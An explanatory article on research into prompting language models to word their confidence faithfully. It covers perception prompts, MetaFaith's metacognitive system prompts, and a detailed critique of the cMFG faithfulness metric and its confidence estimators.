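# Prompts that ask language models to word their confidence faithfully: perception prompts and metacognitive system prompts

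## What it means for a model to word its confidence faithfully

A language model words its confidence faithfully when the strength of its wording matches how sure it is internally. "I think he was born in 1961," for example, signals less confidence than "He was born in 1961." By default, most models sound equally assured whether their knowledge is solid or close to a guess. Researchers have tried to correct this with prompts, which are plain-text instructions that require no retraining. Two kinds of prompt go further than simply asking the model to hedge. A perception prompt asks the model to word its confidence based only on its own perception. A metacognitive system prompt describes the model as keenly aware of its own uncertainty, or asks it to reflect on that uncertainty.

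### Decisiveness, hedges and intrinsic confidence

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these metacognitive system prompts, uses the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". This sentence asserts without qualification that Obama is an American politician, but hedges its second assertion, that he was born in 1961, with the word "possibly". A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "possibly", "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure".

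How confident an assertion sounds to a reader is its linguistic decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it as the probability that someone would give to the assertion being true, judging from the response alone. A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no test for hedging, because "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" both contain hedges and leave a reader with very different impressions. (Doubt can also come through without any hedge, as in "either 1961 or 1962". Yona and colleagues leave such cases out.)

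Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is of a claim. Researchers usually get it by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counting how many of the new answers agree with the original. For example, "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961", while "1962" contradicts it. If 11 of 20 new answers agree and 9 contradict, the intrinsic confidence is 0.55, and "possibly" is a fair word. If all 20 agree, "possibly" is unnecessary hedging. A flat "born in 1961" is too decisive when only 11 agree. Faithfulness drops as the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence grows, in either direction. For a whole dataset, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness with every level of intrinsic confidence weighted equally, and call the resulting score cMFG. A perfect match gives 1, and a model that always sounds certain gets about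 0.5.

The number of agreeing answers is a proxy for a model's intrinsic confidence, which nobody observes directly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three estimators of this confidence on identical model outputs and found that they gave different results for how faithful the models were. The paper suggests that models may not have a single uncertainty signal for their words to match. If so, an answer can be called faithful only relative to a particular estimator.

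### Faithful and factual calibration

Most research on the confidence of language models has been about factual calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a calibrated model assigns 90% to an answer, the answer is correct 90% of the time. Faithful calibration is whether a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

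The two can come apart in a single answer. Take the model above, whose answers about Obama's birth year scatter. It writes "possibly born in 1961", and 1961 is correct. The answer is faithful, yet a score based on correctness marks it down for its doubt. Lin and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which the language model GPT-3 correctly finds that 23 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, and attaches the confidence "Medium". The squared error is 0.25, where full confidence would have earned a perfect 0. (Strictly, calibration is a property of many answers together. If half of the model's "Medium" answers are right, it is well calibrated, and this one answer is no mark against it.)

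Yona and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a thought experiment about a model trained on text from online conspiracy communities. The model has learned a falsehood and states it without hedging every time anyone asks. Its wording is faithful because it matches the model's intrinsic confidence exactly, even though the claim is false. Hedging the claim to correct the model's factual calibration would misrepresent that confidence.

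Users see only a model's words. For those words to help them decide which answers to check, the model's confidence has to track the truth and its wording has to track its confidence. A model that has high confidence in a conspiracy theory and states it firmly is faithful, but it misinforms readers who trust it. A model with excellent internal confidence that writes everything in the same assured tone leaves readers unable to tell which answers are shaky. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is more reasonable to demand than wording that matches the truth. A model whose confidence doesn't distinguish its true answers from its false ones could meet the second demand only by hedging all of them equally, which would be useless, whereas its intrinsic uncertainty is in principle always available to it. That availability is less certain than it looks, because estimators of intrinsic uncertainty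 disagree.

Measurements also suggest that the two properties are distinct. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and correlated each model's faithfulness score with two standard measures of factual calibration error. They describe the correlations as weak to moderate, with most below 0.25 in size, but half of the 32 values in their table are above that. For four versions of the open model Tulu 3, the correlations run from 0.30 to 0.66. Higher scores on the factual measures mean more error, so a positive correlation means that the model tended to be more faithful on the datasets where its factual calibration was worse.

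They then tried adding three methods designed for factual calibration to a plain instruction to hedge. With the instruction alone, faithfulness scores were between 0.51 and 0.62. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities with one fitted number, raised the score in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. The second method weights words by their relevance when estimating uncertainty, and the third prompts the model to gather facts and reflect before stating its confidence. Neither scored above 0.29, far below what a model gets for always sounding certain.

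### Where the prompts go, and what "metacognition" means

A task prompt contains the question and instructions for answering it. An elicitation prompt, such as the perception prompt, is a short instruction to express uncertainty that is added to the task prompt. A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's text and applies to every question that follows. Whoever deploys the model usually writes it. Liu and colleagues put their metacognitive prompts in the system prompt so that they could use the same text for all ten datasets.

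Reasoning models, unlike non-reasoning models, are trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. This complicates the definitions above, because a trace can express doubt at the start and certainty at the end, with many hedged and unhedged assertions in between.

The term "metacognition" comes from psychology. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe it as the ability to recognise one's own successful cognitive processing, for instance in a memory task. They separate metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes their own correct judgments from their incorrect ones, from metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to report high or low confidence. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions and get the same 60 right. The first reports high confidence on 48 of her 60 correct answers (80%) and on 8 of her 40 wrong ones (20%), so her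 sensitivity is good. The second reports high confidence on all 100. He has a strong bias and no sensitivity, because his confidence is the same whether he is right or wrong. Sensitivity also depends on how good people are at the task. Someone who guesses at random can't tell which answers are correct, because they are correct only by luck. Fleming and Lau therefore also use metacognitive efficiency, which measures sensitivity relative to task performance.

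Metacognitive sensitivity in this sense relates confidence to correctness, so it concerns factual rather than faithful calibration. A prompt that tells a model it has high metacognitive sensitivity borrows the psychologists' term, but the researchers then score how well the model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence. Such loose borrowing is common. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

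### From training to prompting

The early work aimed at factual calibration. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied BlenderBot, a chatbot that answered under 5% of their trivia questions correctly but sounded confident on more than a quarter of them. They trained a small network to predict from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was right, then trained the chatbot to reword its answer to express confidence or doubt according to that prediction. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers, out of 3,793, fell from 1,062 to 72.

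Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a statement of confidence, in a number or a word. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, and the target for each was GPT-3's own success rate on problems of that type. The trained model's calibration partly generalized to new kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, its squared error was 22.0 (on a scale where 100 is the worst), against 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did about as well as the constant guess, with an error of 15.5 against 15.3. Lin and colleagues also noted that a well-calibrated model can still be dishonest in a sense, since it could score well by imitating a well-calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. A similar concern later led to faithful calibration as a separate goal.

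In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted chat models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the stated probability had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Phrases from a fixed list, such as "almost certain", did about as well as numbers (0.062). The share of agreeing answers is almost exactly what later work calls intrinsic confidence. A stated probability that is better calibrated than this share must differ from it, so some of the gain in factual calibration was a loss of faithfulness as measured by resampling.

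*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Across five models, stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but it was still difficult to pick out wrong answers by their lower confidence, which is what metacognitive sensitivity measures. The two papers can be reconciled, because a stated probability can be better than the alternative and still be much too high.

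All of these studies measured confidence against correctness, and in the papers from 2022 and 2023 the confidence was usually a separate label attached to the answer. Yona and colleagues instead tested whether the wording of the answer itself matched the model's intrinsic uncertainty. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini (Nano, Pro and Ultra) on two sets of factual questions. PopQA covers people and works, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions contains real user queries. Each model answered under four prompts: a standard question, an instruction to be less specific where its knowledge was thin, an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and the hedging instruction with four worked examples. Gemini Ultra also served as the judge, scoring how decisive each answer was and checking it against 20 resampled ones. The lowest and highest faithfulness scores among the five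 models were as follows.

| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Under the standard prompt, no model hedged any answer, even when its resampled answers disagreed, which is why the scores were so close to 0.5. The models did hedge when asked to. The best score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model fell to 0.53 once the examples were added, and no score on Natural Questions exceeded 0.59. Even in the best combinations, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, because the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that changed when resampled.

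The instruction could also change the answer itself. Under the standard prompt, one model said without hedging that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*. When the prompt told it to hedge and gave examples, it answered that the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

Yona and colleagues concluded that prompting could not easily get the models of the time to word their confidence faithfully. They had tried only a few plain instructions and a handful of examples, and left open whether prompts with far more examples would do better.

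## How faithfulness is scored, and what the score can hide

Most of the scores Yona and colleagues reported were between 0.5 and 0.7, which are hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated. Liu and colleagues tested their metacognitive prompts with a modified version of the same method. In both studies, a judge model rates how decisive each answer sounds and compares the answer with 20 more from the model being tested.

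### Scoring one answer

Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and it was also one of the models they tested. They first prompt it to extract assertions, using worked examples. This step removes hedges, so "I think JJ appears in Criminal Minds season 6, episode 2" becomes the same claim without "I think". An answer like "I don't know which episode you're referring to" contains no assertion, and Liu and colleagues leave such answers out of the dataset score. These were at most 5% of answers in any setting, so leaving them out probably matters little for the published results. But it means a model gets no credit for "I don't know", which is arguably the most faithful answer it can give when its confidence is close to zero.

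A second prompt asks the judge to rate decisiveness from 0 to 1 and again includes examples. A sentence with "probably" is rated 0.689, one with "about even" 0.506, and the flat statement "The answer is 100" 1.0. The judge's scores correlate moderately well with human ratings. One example, which says there is "little chance that anyone other than" the novelist José María Arguedas directed *Mata*, has a strange rating of 0.129. A reader who trusted that sentence would be almost sure that Arguedas was the director. If decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, the rating should be about 0.87. The 0.129 fits the phrase "little chance" taken on its own.

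To estimate confidence, the judge compares each assertion with each of the 20 further answers, scoring 0 if they are consistent, 1 if they are not and 0.5 if it is unclear. The average score is the assertion's inconsistency, and one minus that is its intrinsic confidence. If 8 answers agree with "born in 1961" and 12 contradict it, the inconsistency is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.4. Hedges in the further answers don't affect the score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate, counts "I think he was born in 1961" as agreeing with "1961".

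The two versions of Liu and colleagues' paper describe this formula differently. The version with 16 models describes confidence as the share of answers that are consistent with the assertion, and the conference version as the share that do not contradict it. If 8 answers agree with the assertion, 8 contradict it and 4 are unclear, the first description gives 0.4, the second gives 0.6, and the formula gives 0.5. The judge is told to answer only yes or no, so unclear verdicts should be rare.

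The faithfulness of an answer, F, is then one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

F = 1 − mean of |decisiveness − confidence| over the answer's assertions

Suppose a model writes "Obama is an American politician, born in 1961." All 20 further answers agree with the first assertion and 8 agree with the second. Neither assertion is hedged, so each has a decisiveness of 1.0. The gaps between decisiveness and the share of answers that agree are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so F is 0.70. If the model writes "probably born in 1961" instead, the second assertion's decisiveness falls to 0.69, its gap shrinks to 0.29, and F rises to 0.855.

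A score of 0.70 is high for an answer that states a doubtful date as fact, because the safe claim counts as much as the doubtful one. If the birth year were the whole answer, F would be 0.40 without the hedge and 0.71 with it. If nine safe claims accompanied the unhedged birth year, F would be 0.94. A long answer can therefore score well while sounding certain about its one doubtful claim, which may be the one the user asked about. F also doesn't measure the direction of the error. When confidence is 0.6, a decisiveness of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 0.3 both give 0.70, although only the first would lead a reader to trust the claim too much.

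The worked example assumes that the judge scores the two assertions separately, as Liu and colleagues' main text describes. But one passage of their appendix describes a decisiveness score for each response, and the extracted assertions no longer contain their hedges. If a single score of 0.69 applied to the whole hedged sentence, the gaps would be 0.31 and 0.29, and F would be 0.70, the same as with no hedge.

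This method also has difficulty with doubt expressed without a hedge. One extraction example turns "in either the first or second episode" into two assertions, one for each episode. A model whose answers divide evenly between 1961 and 1962 is entirely faithful when it writes "either 1961 or 1962". But extraction splits that answer into two plain claims, each with a confidence of about 0.5. If the judge gives both a decisiveness of 1.0, F is only 0.50.

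### Beam search and random sampling

Counting agreement makes sense if the further answers are random draws from the model. A model that answers "1961" 55% of the time will then produce it in about 11 of 20 draws. However, Liu and colleagues state in both versions of their paper that they generated the further answers using beam search with a beam size of 20.

Standard beam search does not sample at random. It builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps the 20 most probable partial texts after each step. It ends with 20 different texts, roughly the most probable ones for that question. Each counts once, even if one is far more probable than all the others together.

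This can make the confidence estimate too low. Suppose a model answers with just a year and gives "1961" a probability of 90%. Random draws would give an estimate of about 0.9. A beam of 20 would contain "1961" only once, so if the other 19 texts are all other years, the estimate would be 0.05.

With full sentences, the error can go the other way and overstate confidence. Many of the most probable texts may be rewordings of one answer, such as "He was born in 1961" and "Obama was born in 1961". All 20 texts could then agree, giving a confidence of 1.0, even if the model would name another year in nearly half of its random draws.

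It is unclear how much this affected the published scores. Some software combines beam search with random sampling, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which form they used. Commercial interfaces like those for GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini generally don't offer beam search, so the paper's description may be inexact for these two models. Liu and colleagues intended to measure the share of resampled answers that agree, but it is less certain that they did.

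Random draws also add noise, though this is a smaller problem. If a model's true rate of agreement is 0.5, 20 draws give an estimate between 0.3 and 0.7 about 96% of the time. Even a model whose wording matched its true rate exactly would show some gaps between its wording and the estimate. If its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would score about 0.93 rather than 1.

### From single answers to a dataset

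A simple average of F over a dataset would overstate the faithfulness of any model that was confident about most questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and sounds certain in all of them. Its confidence is about 0.95 for 910 answers, and the other 90 are spread evenly over the lower levels. The average F is 0.905, although the model never hedged.

cMFG corrects for this. It sorts the answers into ten equal bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.0, averages F within each bin, and then averages the ten results. In the example, each of the nine lower bins contains ten answers. The model's cMFG is 0.50, which reflects its failure to hedge much better than 0.905 does.

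The correction makes the score depend heavily on a small share of the answers. In the example, a bin with ten answers counts as much as the bin with 910, so 9% of the answers get 90% of the weight. A few misjudged answers can therefore shift the score noticeably.

An answer with several assertions needs a single confidence value before it can be binned. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues define this value as the average confidence over the answer's assertions. The Obama answer therefore has a confidence of 0.7 and counts as moderately confident, although the model's confidence was high for one assertion and low for the other.

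### The score of wording that ignores confidence

Several papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives this baseline for decisiveness "completely unrelated with confidence". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives it for "random or constant expressed confidence". A calculation shows that the baseline holds only for wording at the extremes.

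Assume that every answer contains one assertion and that the answers fill all ten bins evenly. The model uses the same decisiveness, d, every time. Its confidence, c, varies from 0 to 1. Averaged over all values of c, the gap |d − c| is d²/2 + (1 − d)²/2, where the first term comes from confidence levels below d and the second from levels above it. This simplifies to 1/2 − d(1 − d). The score is one minus the average gap:

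cMFG = 1/2 + d(1 − d)

If decisiveness instead varies at random between 0 and 1, the average of d(1 − d) is 1/6, which gives a score of about 0.67.

| Wording, whatever the confidence | cMFG |
| --- | --- |
| Always certain (d = 1) | 0.50 |
| Always "probably" (d = 0.69) | 0.71 |
| Always at the midpoint (d = 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Random decisiveness | 0.67 |

Any wording that is independent of confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.75 under these assumptions. So 0.5 is the lowest score that such wording can get, and most of it will score higher. (Real answers may bunch together inside a bin, which can move these figures by up to 0.05.)

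*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describes this as weak alignment between wording and confidence, but a model with no alignment could score anywhere in that range. Yona and colleagues' best result, Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on PopQA, is about what a model would get by adding "probably" to every answer. The highest PopQA averages under Liu and colleagues' metacognitive prompts, about 0.75, equal the score for hedging every answer at the midpoint.

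These models may not have hedged indiscriminately, but cMFG alone can't rule it out. A prompt that merely makes a model hedge more will raise the score above 0.5, whether or not the model hedges on the doubtful answers.

A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help to separate these cases. It ignores the exact values and compares only the order. It is 1 if the answers with higher confidence always sound more decisive, and close to 0 if there is no relation. Consider two models:

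- One words every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5. Its cMFG is 0.75, but its wording contains no information about which answers are shaky, and a rank correlation can't even be computed because decisiveness never varies.
- The other raises its decisiveness steadily from 0.8 to 1.0 as its confidence goes from 0 to 1. It sounds far too certain about its guesses, and its cMFG is 0.60. Its rank correlation is a perfect 1.

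A user who learned to read the second model's small differences in tone could sort its answers from least to most certain. The first model's tone can't be used this way, yet its cMFG is higher. Rank correlation alone isn't enough either, because the second model would get a perfect score despite its overconfidence. The two measures roughly parallel Fleming and Lau's distinction between bias and sensitivity, except that here the model's wording is compared with its confidence, whereas they compare confidence with correctness.

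Liu and colleagues report rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of their 16 models. These correlations compare averages across datasets, so they measure whether a model sounds more decisive on datasets where it is more confident. Within each dataset, a model could hedge exactly the answers it is less confident in, even if its dataset averages showed no pattern.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports the correlation between confidence and decisiveness across individual outputs. When confidence was estimated by sampling, the average rank correlation was only 0.104, while a variant of cMFG was about 0.67. A model can evidently get a middling faithfulness score even when its wording is almost unrelated to its confidence.

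### Scores below the possible minimum

The same assumptions also imply a minimum. The worst thing a model can do is to word every answer as the opposite of its confidence, sounding fully certain whenever its confidence is below 0.5 and fully doubtful whenever it is above. The gap then averages 0.75, which leaves a score of 0.25. (If the answers bunch at the least favourable edge of every bin, the minimum is 0.20.)

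Published scores go well below this. Liu and colleagues list 160 scores for models with no uncertainty prompt. Eleven are below 0.25, and eight of these are below 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both score 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model must decide whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination. The largest Tulu 3 model scores 0.13 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The conference version still includes low scores, such as 0.14 for a smaller Tulu 3 model on science questions.

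At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong for these results. Answers with several assertions can score below 0.25 if the model hedges the claims it is sure of and states the ones it doubts without hedging. That is unlikely here, because Liu and colleagues found that models without an uncertainty prompt often didn't hedge at all and had an average decisiveness near 1.0. When no assertion is hedged, F equals the answer's average confidence, however many assertions it has. With all ten bins filled, the result would be close to 0.50.

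Empty bins are a more plausible explanation. A model that answers easy questions consistently may have no answers with a confidence of 0.2 or 0.3, which leaves those bins empty. The calculation could skip them or fill them with a substitute value. This choice greatly affects the score, as the following figures for a model that always sounds certain show.

| Bins that contain answers | Score if empty bins are skipped | Score if empty bins count as 0 |
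| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top five (confidence above 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Top bin only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bottom bin only | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A model that gives the same answers every time and states them without hedging is faithful. But if empty bins count as 0, it scores 0.10 and looks like one of the least faithful models in the study.

The 16-model version of Liu and colleagues' paper describes the metric as using ten bins but gives no rule for empty ones. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, two of whose authors also worked on MetaFaith, suggests that empty bins are given a substitute value, because it criticises standard cMFG for penalising models over "imputed bins". Its example is a perfectly faithful model that scores "well below 1.0" only because its confidence is always between 0.6 and 1.0. The paper doesn't state the substitute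 value, but if it were 0, the model would score 0.40. For its own tests, the paper uses a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

This makes it likely that substitute values can lower scores of this type, but it doesn't show that they caused any particular score. They can't fully explain the zeros on HaluEval, because a model that sounds certain would still score about 0.10 even if its top bin were filled with a substitute value. A score of 0.00 would require confidence estimates near zero for almost every answer, or some failure in scoring them.

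If empty bins did count as 0, some of Liu and colleagues' other findings would need rechecking. The Tulu 3 models scored higher where their factual calibration was worse and also where their accuracy was lower. Such a rule would produce this pattern, because difficult questions spread a model's answers across more bins. The collapse of faithfulness under two of the three factual calibration methods is also suspect. For the method that weights words by relevance, all 16 scores are between 0.10 and 0.17, lower than even perfectly reversed wording would get with all bins filled.

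### Other ways to estimate confidence

Resampling is only one way to estimate a model's confidence in an ordinary answer. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replaced it with five alternatives and recalculated cMFG for four models on PopQA:

- **Sequence probability** uses the probability that the model assigns to its exact answer, obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens.
- **P(True)** shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true".
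- **One stated probability** asks the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct.
- **Four guesses** asks for four guesses, each with a probability.
- **Averaged stated confidence** collects 20 pairs of answers and stated confidences and combines them into one value.

The lowest and highest scores among the four models are below. The resampling scores come from the paper's other tables. The basic prompt is a plain instruction to hedge when uncertain.

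| Confidence measure | No uncertainty prompt | Basic prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | 0.50–0.59 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Sequence probability | 0.13–0.53 | 0.09–0.44 |
| P(True) | 0.01–0.48 | 0.07–0.41 |
| One stated probability | 0.11–0.37 | 0.15–0.36 |
| Four guesses | 0.36–0.52 | 0.43–0.52 |
| Averaged stated confidence | 0.02–0.08 | 0.04–0.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the alternatives align poorly with decisiveness. For stated probabilities, they infer that models' numerical confidence is only weakly related to the confidence they express in words.

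The scores don't support that conclusion very well. Of the 40 scores for the alternatives, 22 are below 0.25, so empty bins may be distorting this comparison too. Stated probabilities are especially prone to this because Xiong and colleagues found most of them in a narrow range that covers only two or three of the ten bins. A model that states 95% and also sounds certain is consistent, but it could still score about 0.10 if the other bins counted as 0.

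Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, so an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of only 0.12. It also divides a model's confidence among different wordings of the same fact. Liu and colleagues write the measure as one minus the probability of the answer, which is a measure of uncertainty, and their paper doesn't mention reversing it. If they compared it with decisiveness in that form, a model would have seemed most faithful when it sounded sure of improbable answers.

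Liu and colleagues chose resampling partly because it is well established and needs no access to a model's internals, and partly because the alternatives had aligned poorly with decisiveness in preliminary experiments. The second reason is risky because the study is meant to test whether wording matches confidence, and choosing the confidence estimate that best matches the wording will tend to make models look more faithful. A fairer test of an estimator would leave the wording out, for example by checking how well 20 draws predict the model's next 100 answers.

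## How the prompts are written

Each prompt points the model to something it might consult, such as its internal confidence or the way people talk. None of the prompts describes how researchers will estimate the model's confidence or mentions resampled answers or the agreement between them.

### The perception prompt and its siblings

Liu and colleagues wrote four elicitation prompts of one sentence each.

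| Prompt | What it asks for | What the model should consult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | If uncertain, convey this by "precisely hedging this answer" | Nothing specific |
| Genuine | Hedging that is "faithful to your GENUINE internal confidence or uncertainty" | Its internal confidence |
| Human | Confidence or uncertainty conveyed "as a human would" | How people express doubt |
| Perception | Confidence or uncertainty "based solely on your OWN perception" | Its own perception and nothing else |

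The basic prompt applies only if the model is uncertain, but it doesn't explain how to tell. The genuine prompt opens with an unconditional instruction to hedge, so a model that took it literally would hedge even an answer it was sure of. The human and perception prompts both ask for a "degree of confidence or uncertainty", so either a firm statement or a hedge can satisfy them.

A weakness of the human prompt is that people's habits are a poor guide to a particular model's confidence. For example, most people would sound unsure about who wrote an obscure film, but if a model gives the same name in all 20 further answers, imitating those people would make it less faithful.

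The perception prompt uses "solely" and the capitalised "OWN" to exclude outside guides, but it doesn't explain what perception means for a language model. A person could go by a feeling of knowing or not knowing. A model may have something comparable in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, but the prompt can't ensure that the model draws on them when it words its confidence.

Other instructions in the task prompt can also conflict with the elicitation prompt. For a simple factual question, the elicitation prompt comes straight after the question and before the word "Answer". For a maths problem, it follows an instruction to give "only the final answer, with MINIMAL intermediate steps". A model can hardly obey both instructions fully, since a hedge isn't part of the final answer. Low faithfulness on maths may therefore be partly due to the task prompt.

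### Rewording the prompts for reasoning traces

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* adapts the prompts to reasoning traces. The new perception prompt begins with "In your reasoning trace", drops "about your answer", and still ends with "based solely on your OWN perception". The prompt now comes before the task.

This changes where the hedges should appear. Suppose the question is when Obama was born. Under the original prompt, the model should hedge the sentence that gives the year. Under the new one, it could write "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" in its trace, then answer "1961" without a hedge, and still follow the instruction. That suits the study, which scores the steps of the trace, but doesn't help a user who reads only the final answer.

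The other three prompts changed more. The basic version now applies to any step that "feels uncertain". The genuine version instructs the model to hedge where its evidence is weak or its logic speculative. These conditions describe the argument as much as the model's confidence. The human version instructs the model to use "natural expressions of doubt or hesitation" and no longer mentions confidence, so it encourages only doubt.

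The paper also lists three new prompts. One asks the model to monitor how its confidence changes from step to step, another to mention when it changes its mind, and the third to name missing information that would make it more certain. The main comparison uses only the perception prompt, both alone and with a metacognitive system prompt.

### Longer prompts, and prompts aimed at accuracy

Liu and colleagues also tried twelve longer strategies, each added to the basic prompt. Several prescribe a procedure. The step-by-step prompt instructs the model to draft an answer, reflect on how certain it is and revise the wording to fit. The two-stage prompt requests a similar revision in a second message, after the model has answered. Others give the model a character or a situation, describing it as a "shy and bashful" assistant, a light bulb that flickers when the answer is doubtful, or someone who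 has grown careful after an overconfident mistake. Another has the model invent a suitable persona for itself. One promises a reward for wording that reflects the model's confidence, whether or not the answer is correct, and one allows fillers such as "uh" and "I guess".

Two more of the twelve make claims about the model's self-knowledge that closely resemble MetaFaith's. One begins "You possess a perfect internal model of epistemic certainty", and the other describes "an expert communicator with strong metacognitive awareness". The paper counts both as ordinary prompting strategies, so its comparison of ordinary with metacognitive prompts doesn't fully separate the two kinds.

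The remaining two strategies use worked examples, and they are the only ones that contain information about the particular model's confidence. For each model, the researchers picked ten questions that it had answered with a confidence of 1.0 and ten with a confidence of 0.75 or less. They rewrote the answers by hand so that the wording fitted the confidence, and each prompt then showed two examples of each kind. (A confidence of 0.75 is fairly high, so some of the "uncertain" examples may not have been very doubtful.)

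The step-by-step prompt draws on Wang and Zhao's *Metacognitive prompting improves understanding in large language models* (2024), one of several earlier papers that used metacognitive prompts to improve task performance. The instruction for the model to clarify its understanding of "the context sentence" is apparently left over from language-understanding tasks, since the factual questions in this test don't have one.

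Reflection can make a model both more accurate and more faithful, but a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other. Suppose a model first answers that A. R. Rahman produced the film *Yuva*, which Mani Ratnam actually produced. If reflection leads the model to change its answer to Ratnam, a prompt aimed at accuracy has succeeded, even if the model is close to guessing and states the new name without a hedge. A prompt aimed at faithfulness can succeed even if the model still answers Rahman, as long as it makes clear how unsure it is.

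### How MetaFaith produces a system prompt

MetaFaith has one language model write system prompts for others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers describe a strategy in a short paragraph, for example that the prompt should tell the model it has high metacognitive sensitivity.
2. They insert this paragraph into a master prompt. This is a fixed template that asks for ten system prompts to help "any LLM express its confidence faithfully". It also asks for variety in wording and length.
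3. A generator model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes the ten prompts.
4. The researchers put one of these in the system prompt of the model they are testing. The basic prompt stays in the task.

Two generators each produced ten prompts per strategy, so every strategy has 20 versions, and the published scores are averages over them. Liu and colleagues wanted to show that the strategy works regardless of wording. They tested most of the twelve longer strategies less strictly, trying five to ten wordings and reporting only the best. Using a generator doesn't seem to be essential, because prompts written by people did about as well in early experiments.

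The basic prompt stays in the task, so the experiments measure what a metacognitive system prompt adds to a request to hedge, not what it would do alone.

### The three strategies

M+Reflect asks the model to reflect before it answers, possibly by writing out "meta-thoughts". In the sample prompt, the model must first "identify where your uncertainty originates" from four options: lack of knowledge, ambiguous phrasing, insufficient context and conflicting information. It then gives a clearly marked final answer that includes any hedges. Because the instruction presupposes some uncertainty, it could lead a model to express doubt about an easy question. The study also limits every output to 250 tokens, which leaves little space for reflection.

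MetSens tells the model that it has high metacognitive sensitivity, and doesn't require any written reflection. The strategy description briefly explains to the generator how psychologists use the term and says that the aim is to close the gap between a model's intrinsic uncertainty and its wording. The sample prompt tells the model that it has "a precise internal sense" of how confident it is, and that it should communicate this confidence "not as an afterthought, but as an integral part of your answer".

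The prompt offers no evidence for this claim, which may well be false. Liu and colleagues designed MetaFaith partly because earlier researchers had attributed the mismatch between models' wording and their confidence to weak metacognition, yet the prompt describes models' metacognition as strong. A false description could still be useful if it changed how a model writes, but better scores wouldn't show that the description was true.

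MetSens+Hedge combines the same metacognitive claim with a list of hedges, each paired with a number. Liu and colleagues used this strategy for their main results because it had performed best in preliminary experiments. Their HedgeOnly control keeps the list but omits the claim.

### The hedge list

The list contains 17 phrases. Here they are in order, with their values rounded to two decimal places.

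| Above 0.5 | Value | Below 0.5 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost certain | 0.92 | probably not | 0.25 |
| highly likely | 0.87 | we doubt | 0.22 |
| very good chance | 0.81 | unlikely | 0.21 |
| we believe | 0.75 | improbable | 0.17 |
| likely | 0.71 | chances are slight | 0.14 |
| probably | 0.69 | little chance | 0.13 |
| probable | 0.68 | highly unlikely | 0.11 |
| better than even | 0.58 | almost no chance | 0.07 |
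| about even | 0.51 | | |

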